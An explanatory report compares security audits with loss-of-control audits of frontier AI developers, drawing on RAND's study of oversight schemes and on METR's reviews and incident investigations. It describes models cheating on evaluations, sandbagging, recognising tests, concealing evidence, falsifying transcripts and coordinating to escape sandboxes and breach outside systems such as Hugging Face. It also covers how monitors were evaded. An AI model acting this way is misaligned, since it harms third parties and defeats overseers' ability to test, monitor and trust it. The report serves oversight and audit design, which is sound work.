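Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors with graded certificates and "specialty endorsements". They do not detail how these would divide the two risks. Read alongside ISO's rules, the proposal would allow a single overseer to approve one firm to audit security, another to audit loss of control and a third to audit both.

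### RAND's lessons and four models

Mitch and colleagues wanted to know what would make AI developers adopt strong security. They compared American schemes for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the power grid, classified contracts, defence suppliers, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time.

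The schemes were created for different reasons. Payment card and power companies feared that one careless member would endanger everyone. Rules for nuclear and chemical plants exist because most victims of a disaster would be outsiders, so the owner has too little reason to pay for enough protection. Other schemes protect sensitive data that patients or the government have handed over. Mitch and colleagues think any of these reasons could justify a scheme for AI, but theft of the weights most resembles the chemical and nuclear cases, since the public would bear much of the harm.

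The main lesson from these industries is that a scheme needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, independent checks and a way to enforce the result. NERC, for example, began with voluntary standards, and some power companies did not fully follow them until Congress authorised penalties in 2005. The American health department had the legal power to protect patients' records but too few staff. Its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. Delays at FedRAMP led some agencies to use cloud services it had not approved.

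Requirements can be too detailed or too vague. Requiring a fence at every site makes little sense for a laboratory in the middle of a university campus, where locks on one building would do more. But if a site is only required to be "secure", the auditor has to decide what is enough. Requirements also become outdated, as when the government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

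The clearest finding is that when officials independently audited health organisations and defence suppliers, they found widespread failures that self-assessments had not revealed. When overseers find a failure, they usually ask for repairs and save penalties for serious or repeated cases. They also often advise companies on how to comply. That helps small firms but fits poorly with CMMC's ban on assessing one's own advice, and an AI scheme would need to keep advising and assessing separate.

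From these cases, the study develops four models for AI security. The ratings are the researchers' judgements.

| Model | Who would run it | Who takes part | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the US Department of Commerce | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
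| Industry certification | A consortium of AI developers and others | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No single body | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low | Low |

Under government-enforced standards, the regulator would sort developers into risk tiers by the computing power they use for training. Developers would submit security plans and quarterly risk reports, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and the regulator could suspend a developer's operations. The federal scheme could only withdraw its authorisation, which would have little effect on a developer with no federal customers. The industry consortium could expel a member and announce the expulsion, but it might also keep its standards low so that members stay.

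Mitch and colleagues do not say whether the same auditors should also examine loss of control. They place the government model in an "AI Safety and Security Institute", a name that would suit a single overseer for both risks. But they intend it to prevent theft, misuse and compromise of AI models, so it would work equally well if a different body handled loss of control.

The study appeared before the CMMC pause and describes the department's move to outside assessments as a response to failed self-reporting. The pause does not contradict that explanation, but it gives more weight to the study's warning that security rules can drive small firms out of a market.

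### Certificates and breaches

There is little evidence on whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which of the schemes they studied produced the best security, because companies publish little about how well their defences work.

Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared American hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. The researchers found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders, which are among the greatest dangers to an AI developer. The hospitals also attested to their own compliance, so the study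 provides little evidence about outside audits.

The British government reports that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic certificate, make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, so it is unclear from this figure alone how much of the difference is due to the certificate.

Other research shows that a certificate can be wrong. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with known flaws and had six approved scanning services examine it. None fully followed the card industry's scanning rules, and some would have certified a shop with serious weaknesses. The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent broke at least one rule that should have made them non-compliant.

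This evidence makes it plausible that certification reduces ordinary attacks when someone checks the controls properly. It is almost no use for judging the effect on theft by states, which would appear so rarely in breach statistics that even a scheme that prevented half of it would barely change them.

### What AI developers could borrow

The rules for admitting auditors transfer best. An AI scheme could adopt CMMC's background checks, its ban on assessors reviewing their own advice, and its requirement that assessors secure their own systems. Cost would be less of an obstacle than it was for defence suppliers, because there are few frontier developers and most are very large. A $200,000 quote that might ruin a five-person firm is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing power. A small company that reaches the frontier would still need help with the cost. The shortage of auditors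 would also be different, because an AI scheme would need a few people with very rare skills rather than thousands of ordinary assessors.

Audit schedules from other high-risk industries are too infrequent for frontier AI developers. Most of the schemes in the table check a company thoroughly once every one to three years, and a frontier developer may release several models and open a new data centre in that time. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic deep reviews with continuous monitoring, and add reviews after a major release or a serious incident. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An auditor could, for example, tie a favourable finding to the list of sites that hold the model weights, so that the finding lapses when the developer adds a site.

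Witnesses at the November hearing complained that officials mark too much defence information as sensitive, which forces suppliers to secure whole systems for the sake of a few documents. Model weights are easier to single out for protection, because a developer can identify the file and count the copies. Research secrets are more like the engineering drawings that one witness described, which a company cannot censor without removing the details its subcontractors need. A developer that labels everything secret would make its audit expensive and probably train its staff to ignore the labels.

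Schemes designed to keep services running can even increase the risk of theft when applied to model weights. A bank or power company prepares for an attack by keeping backups and spare systems so that it can recover quickly, but each backup of a model's weights is another copy to guard. Schemes for customer data also suit model weights poorly. A company that leaks a million records can warn the customers and pay compensation, and most of its other records may still be safe, whereas someone who steals a model has all of it. Penalties after a theft are therefore a poor substitute for a check before the developer trains or stores a more dangerous model, much as a nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor.

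The nuclear exercises look like the closest match, since the guards protect one dangerous thing against an attacker of defined strength. However, US rules do not require a nuclear operator to protect its plant against attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments. The operator prepares for terrorists and saboteurs and leaves hostile states to the armed forces. An AI developer cannot leave them to the armed forces, because SL4 and SL5 address theft by states, and the attack may come through the developer's own network or staff.

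The American programme for classified contracts guards secrets against foreign states. Contractors must follow detailed rules for handling classified material. A government agency oversees them and can withdraw a company's clearance, and employees who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison. Firms that find this too burdensome can give up classified work. A frontier developer could probably adopt such rules for the few people and machines that handle its most valuable weights, but not for a whole company that hires researchers from many countries and serves customers around the world.

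## What an audit for loss of control checks, and who can do it

An auditor of loss-of-control risk starts with the developer's risk report, whereas a security auditor starts with the assets to protect. In the report, the developer usually claims that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. The auditor tests what the models can do, whether they tend to act against instructions, and whether the safeguards would detect and stop such actions. The auditor then judges whether the developer's conclusion follows, and states how confident it is and what it could not see.

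Much of the public record of loss-of-control audits comes from METR, a non-profit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and examined models at several other developers.

### The developer's argument

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) examined the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models the company offered that summer. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against human intentions.

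They considered nine ways this could happen. For example, a model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide flaws in code, tamper with the training data of later models, or copy itself to outside machines. Three general claims supported their conclusion on all nine. The first was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second was that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, even when told to. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

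An auditor needs to know how much of the conclusion depends on each claim. If a model can't carry out a long plan, its goals matter less. Once it can, the conclusion depends on the other two claims, which are much harder to test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which findings would change the conclusion if wrong.

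### What the model can do

METR usually measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take such a person four hours. The model may finish them much faster, and the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

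To find the horizon, METR has the model attempt many software tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

The exponent k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, that chance is one half for any k.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual refusals) and the model's unedited chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained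 the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. The table's last column applies the formula to a 40-hour task, with k set to 1 for simplicity.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
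| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 87% |

Counting cheated attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that best measure a strong model's ability, so the interval was enormous. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

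An auditor of loss-of-control risk has a further reason to distrust the lowest figure, because the standard method counts it as a failure when a model exploits holes in the test environment. A model may do this only to get a higher score, but it would need much the same skill to get around its safeguards.

This problem grew quickly. In November 2025, METR could still place the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, between 75 and 350 minutes and call the model a low-risk step. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with almost 900 times for Sol with cheating left out.

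METR was still able to conclude, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol is also below "High", the next threshold down. METR did not endorse that claim in its published summary, so readers cannot treat the evaluation as confirmation.

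### Whether a good result is real

A low score is reassuring only if the model couldn't have done better. Testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone ran it, say, 1,000 times on each task and took the most common answer. METR judged this too expensive to create a sabotage risk, but a cheaper method could have changed that judgment. Auditors therefore need to know about any tool or setting that makes the model perform better inside the company.

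A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would gain little from this, because a model that seems unreliable gets less work and fewer permissions. METR disagreed, arguing that a model with hidden goals might benefit if researchers underestimated it while it waited for a better opportunity.

Auditors can look for sandbagging by reading a model's chain of thought. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically, and it uncovered many cases of cheating.

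The method works only if the written reasoning is an accurate record of the model's reasoning. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. The model may stop cheating, or it may just stop writing the plan down. METR therefore sends developers an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, including that they did not train the model this way.

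In answer to one of these questions, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what its employees believed. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

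Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous because the model may have recognised the test. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not sustain a deception on complex tasks without revealing it in its reasoning. METR mostly agreed, but thought that recognising a test might be too simple for that argument to apply. A model might learn to behave well whenever it recognises a test, without reasoning about it, much as a driver slows down on seeing a police car.

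Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the developer rewards those that score well, could teach such a habit. Some approaches score well without doing the work, and Anthropic trained Opus 4 against the ones it caught. That may have taught the model either to do the work or to avoid getting caught. Anthropic pointed out that mentions of such tricks in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as the tricks themselves. METR did not find this convincing, because nobody knows which rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide what it does. METR still considered dangerous concealment unlikely, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities, but that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.

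Researchers can check their own detection methods by training a model to misbehave in a known way and asking colleagues to find the fault. Anthropic reported successful trials of this kind. METR replied that the planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trials showed little about rare or subtle ones.

OpenAI shared incidents in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR saw Sol cheat and reason a good deal about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because its staff would then probably notice worse tendencies too. If the next model misbehaves much less, training may have solved the problem, or it may have taught the model to avoid detection. METR thinks that testing before release cannot show which of these happened, and that auditors would need deep access to a company's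 internal systems to find out.

### Whether the safeguards would work

A developer's main internal safeguards are limits on what AI agents may do and programs that monitor the agents' actions and reasoning. These monitors, which are often AI models themselves, alert staff to anything suspicious. An auditor asks which agents the monitors cover, how often they miss misbehaviour, and how quickly people respond to an alert.

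No ready-made test exists for whether monitors catch a model's misbehaviour. During the pilot review, METR considered running its own examples of misbehaviour through Anthropic's monitors, but dropped the idea because the examples did not resemble what the monitors were designed to detect. It recommended that Anthropic test the monitors on models trained to misbehave and on incidents that people had already found.

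People can also play the part of the model. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, and that autumn one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, both tests found previously unknown weaknesses. At Anthropic, the tester got past monitors with modest effort, but METR (2026) concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the tester could plan in private, whereas a model would have had to plan where the monitors could read its reasoning. That conclusion depends on the assumption that models write their plans down, which METR had questioned for simple tasks.

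### Whether the conclusion follows

A developer can reach the right conclusion from poor evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, especially AI research. This matters for loss of control because a company whose models improve very quickly has less time to find out whether each one is safe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

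Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey. One is that the lowest answer available for the model's chance of matching such a researcher within three months was "unlikely", defined as under 50 per cent. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40 per cent or zero.

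Five employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR thought such follow-ups could push people towards reassuring answers, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It also criticised the survey's wording, which referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

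The argument also had a gap. Even if Anthropic had shown that Opus 4.6 could not automate all AI research, progress could still speed up enormously if a model ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A plain pass or fail would have hidden this difference by either endorsing a weak survey or suggesting a danger that METR did not believe in.

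### The verdict and what the public can check

METR's main reviews differ widely in scope and access.

| Subject | Dates | What METR could examine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, one staff interview | METR agreed that the risk was very low, with doubts about test recognition and hidden reasoning |
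| Automated research, in Anthropic's February 2026 report | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | Confidential supplement, survey questions, answers to follow-up questions | METR agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report showed it |
| AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Assessment of 16 February to 16 March 2026; report in May | Each company's best internal models with their raw reasoning; confidential facts about use and monitoring | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones |
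| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research | 12 August to 29 October 2026; report on 5 November | Training and computing data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Progress about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI |

In the pilot, METR rated the quality of the reasoning and evidence behind each of Anthropic's claims. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. The audit thus improved the report, but the public saw only the revised version.

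METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers whole companies rather than single models, so it includes models the public had never used. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt a rogue deployment) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

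The four companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove confidential details, and any of them could have left the project without the public finding out. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not central to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learn something about the industry, but not which company has the weakest safeguards.

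Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because its best tests had become too easy for the models. METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Zvi, probably referring to this review, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR criticized the methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

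METR's review of the section on automated research is dated 5 November. That day METR also published the results of what The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Anthropic's own index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader estimate was a doubling, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

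In informal polls, employees estimated a far larger gain, saying that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. If, for example, AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project takes 54 per cent of its former time, so it moves only about 1.8 times as fast.

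METR had far more access in this investigation than in the pilot, but the public can check less of its evidence. In the pilot, Anthropic made small redactions that METR considered justified. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the removal by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. METR accepts that readers now have to trust its judgement more than they should, and readers who doubt its competence or independence have little other evidence to rely on.

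### The skills an auditor needs

METR's disagreements with developers suggest which skills an audit team needs. Some members must be able to get a model to perform at its full ability, which takes practice with prompts, tools and the software around it. Others must know experimental design and statistics. METR distrusted the February survey partly because its own controlled trials had shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

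The team also needs people who have trained large models. Without them, METR might not have seen that penalising the tricks Anthropic caught could teach a model to hide others. Specialists in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, could help auditors when the chain of thought doesn't show what they need to know, for example by looking for signs that a model has recognised that it is being tested. Their methods cannot yet prove that a model has no hidden goals. Someone also has to judge the argument as a whole, notice when a claim covers less than the conclusion requires, and keep asking questions when a company's answer seems too neat.

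Few of these people would know how to check staff vetting or data-centre security. METR did not closely examine Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous research, because it lacked expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This gap in expertise concerned research in those fields rather than a company's own defences, but it suggests that even the best-known auditor of loss-of-control risk would need specialists before it could lead a joint audit that also covered security.

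### No standard and no track record

Loss-of-control auditors have no equivalent of ISO/IEC 27001 or CMMC, which each have an agreed list of controls and a body that approves the auditors. METR describes its work with the four companies as a process with "no established template". METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, 15 of which test particular models rather than review a company's safeguards or arguments.

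They also have no record of catastrophes to check their verdicts against, and a period without catastrophes doesn't help much. Suppose an auditor estimates a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each of ten cases, and none occurs. The chance of that result is about 90 per cent if the estimate is right, and still about 60 per cent if the true risk is 5 per cent. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the auditor underestimated the risk by a factor of five.

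Defenders of early audits can reply that security auditing also began before there was an agreed standard, and that without that early work nobody would have had the experience to write one. Teams working for the US military were breaking into computers to expose weaknesses by the early 1970s, but the Department of Defense did not publish general criteria for evaluating secure computers until 1983. Britain's BS 7799, the forerunner of ISO/IEC 27001, followed in 1995.

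This is a good reason to start auditing now, but it doesn't justify trusting the results as much as those of a mature profession. Security auditors learned from frequent break-ins, most of which their victims survived. Auditors of loss of control will have to learn from smaller incidents, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and from predictions that they can check within months. METR urged Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance before testing them.

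An overseer could also build a track record for would-be auditors by giving them a set of models, some with planted faults, and counting how many faults they find and how many sound models they wrongly flag. The faults would have to be rare and subtle to meet METR's objection to Anthropic's trials. Natural faults might still be harder to find than planted ones, but the overseer would have a reason to admit one auditor and reject another.

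## Where the two audits examine the same controls

The two audits need different skills, but both auditors check many of the same machines. For example, a block on outgoing traffic stops a thief's program and a developer's own AI agent in the same way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security and alignment as separate goals, but the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives theft of the weights and models that hack their way out as reasons for the same hardening work. The company took three measures that each help against both dangers. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to the weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and extended its monitoring of individual machines.

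The table lists questions each auditor might ask about five shared controls. These questions are inferred from how the two audits work, not taken from an existing standard.

| Control | Security auditor's question | Loss-of-control auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | Who can read the weights, and could a thief take over one of their accounts? | What can each AI agent read, change or run, and does its task require all of that? |
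| Isolation of test environments | Could an intruder get from a test environment to the weights? | Could a model under test reach the internet, other systems or other agents? |
| Outbound network limits | How long would it take to copy the weights out, and would anyone notice? | Could a model copy itself out, or use a permitted connection to act on outside systems? |
| Activity logs | Could an intruder or a dishonest employee erase the traces? | Do the logs include the model's reasoning, and could the model falsify them? |
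| Approval by two people | Could one bribed employee get around the second approval? | Could an AI agent give one of the approvals, or mislead the people who give them? |

The same control can pass one audit and fail the other. A yearly cap on outgoing data, an example from RAND, would make a thief wait 20 years for a full copy of the weights, but it wouldn't stop an AI agent from sending the few lines of text needed to rent an outside computer or instruct another program.

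Approvals raise a similar problem when one AI agent writes a change to the monitoring software and another reviews it. The records show two accounts and two approvals, which might satisfy a security auditor looking for a bribed engineer. But if both agents are copies of the same model, they may share the same faults, and OpenAI has already seen GPT-5.6 Sol try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A loss-of-control auditor would probably want at least one approval from a person who understands the change.

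### A model is already inside

An intruder must first get in, by stealing a password, recruiting an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Security teams watch for signs of this, such as a login from an unknown device. The developer gives an AI agent a login, a task and permission to use certain tools, so an auditor who looks only for unauthorized users will not flag it.

Agents also work much faster than people. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). That is an average of about nine a minute. When agents found a promising method of attack, hundreds of others switched to it. It is unclear where hundreds of copies of one model belong on RAND's scale of attackers. Some controls designed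 for human attackers may also be too slow. RAND's SL3 allows seven days for installing critical security updates, which is longer than the agents took to exchange those messages and files.

Defenders have some advantages over a model that they lack against a spy. They can read its written reasoning, switch it off, and run it again under slightly different conditions to see what changes. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the July pace, agents could exchange more than 500 messages in that hour. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

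### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off the safeguards in customers' versions so the results would show the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. The main models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

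The isolation failed at a service the sandboxes shared. Agents needed it to install software, but they also used it to leave messages for one another and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, with about 700 agents taking part.

Better isolation would have stopped the attack but not changed what the agents were trying to do. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was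 outside their task. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the limits of their environment, and that such behaviour had become more common during one of the research model's training runs.

Staff had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' logins and blocked the known routes. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

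Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI writes that in early July its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

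The July repairs made sense for a software fault, but they could not remove behaviour the models had learned. The research model had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and its agents soon found another way to do both. OpenAI now says such behaviour does not always fit neatly into its "safety" or "security" incident categories.

### Who investigated

The outside investigators divided their work along similar lines. OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to validate its account of what the agents had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how other companies were affected. METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent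 of the security breach, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the company's planned repairs.

This division left the behavioural investigators unable to settle a security question that affected their evidence, namely whether agents had altered the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by the previous day agents had enough control of the underlying systems that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have materially changed the evidence, but they had no transcripts from the later intrusion and could not rule this out.

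The transcripts were not completely reliable either, because about 7 per cent contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but successful falsification would have been harder to notice. The investigators also had to rely heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the enormous amount of text. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

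The Decoder reports that METR wants a complete investigation, in which independent researchers would trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests took place in environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either knowing, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

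The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for about three months, and doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The evidence had been in the records since January, so an auditor who checked only that logs existed would have found nothing wrong.

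Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment. In a later assessment, it withdrew that judgement, which had relied too much on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation. The company now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task.

To test this, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and gave it clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. One of its new monitoring methods would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was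 simulated.

The change of diagnosis matters for how auditors divide their work. If auditors had relied on Anthropic's first account, they might have sent the case to the security auditor alone, and nobody would have examined why the models kept going. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute that summer, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions. A check for open connections would not have helped there, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

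### Which auditor would have covered each failure

Neither company had separate auditors for the two risks in the sense used here, so the table is inferred from what each kind of audit normally covers.

| Failure | Security auditor | Loss-of-control auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a shared service let OpenAI's agents out | Yes, because an intruder could use them too | Only if the audit tests containment |
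| Agents used a valid login to exchange messages | Perhaps not, because the login and the service were both permitted | Yes, if the auditor looks at groups of agents |
| OpenAI's tests continued after the June alert and resumed after the July repairs | Yes, as a failure of incident response | Yes, as a failure to respond to misbehaviour |
| Training rewarded ways around limits | No | Yes |
| Irregular's test environments had internet access | Only if the audit covers suppliers | Only if the auditor checks the connection itself |
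| Claude models kept attacking despite signs that their targets were real | No | Yes |

The open test environments are the easiest to overlook, because each auditor could do the assigned work well and still miss the open connection. Anthropic says that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems. A security auditor working from a list of places that hold weights, secrets or customer data could reasonably leave that infrastructure out. A loss-of-control auditor might read the transcripts and accept the statement that the models had no internet access.

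Both auditors have a reason to examine how OpenAI responds to the alerts. It is useful if both do, but each may assume that the other is checking.

### The arithmetic of a gap

Suppose an auditor who checks for a given fault finds it 80 per cent of the time. If two auditors check for it independently, both miss it only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the chance of finding it rises to 96 per cent. If each assumes the other is responsible for it, neither checks and the chance falls to zero.

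A second auditor therefore raises the chance of finding a fault by 16 percentage points if both auditors cover it, but if neither does, the chance is 80 points lower than with a single auditor who covers everything. Separate auditors find more faults on average only if the faults that both cover outnumber the faults that neither covers by more than five to one.

Independence here means that one auditor's failure makes the other's no more likely. In practice, both may interview the same engineers, read the same faulty network diagram or use the same AI model to search the logs. A simple formula includes this overlap:

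Chance that at least one finds the fault = 96% − 16% × r

Here r is the correlation between the auditors' misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always miss the same faults). At r = 0.5, the chance that at least one auditor finds a fault both cover falls to 88 per cent, and each fault that neither covers cancels the benefit of having both cover ten others. At r = 1, the second auditor finds no faults that the first missed.

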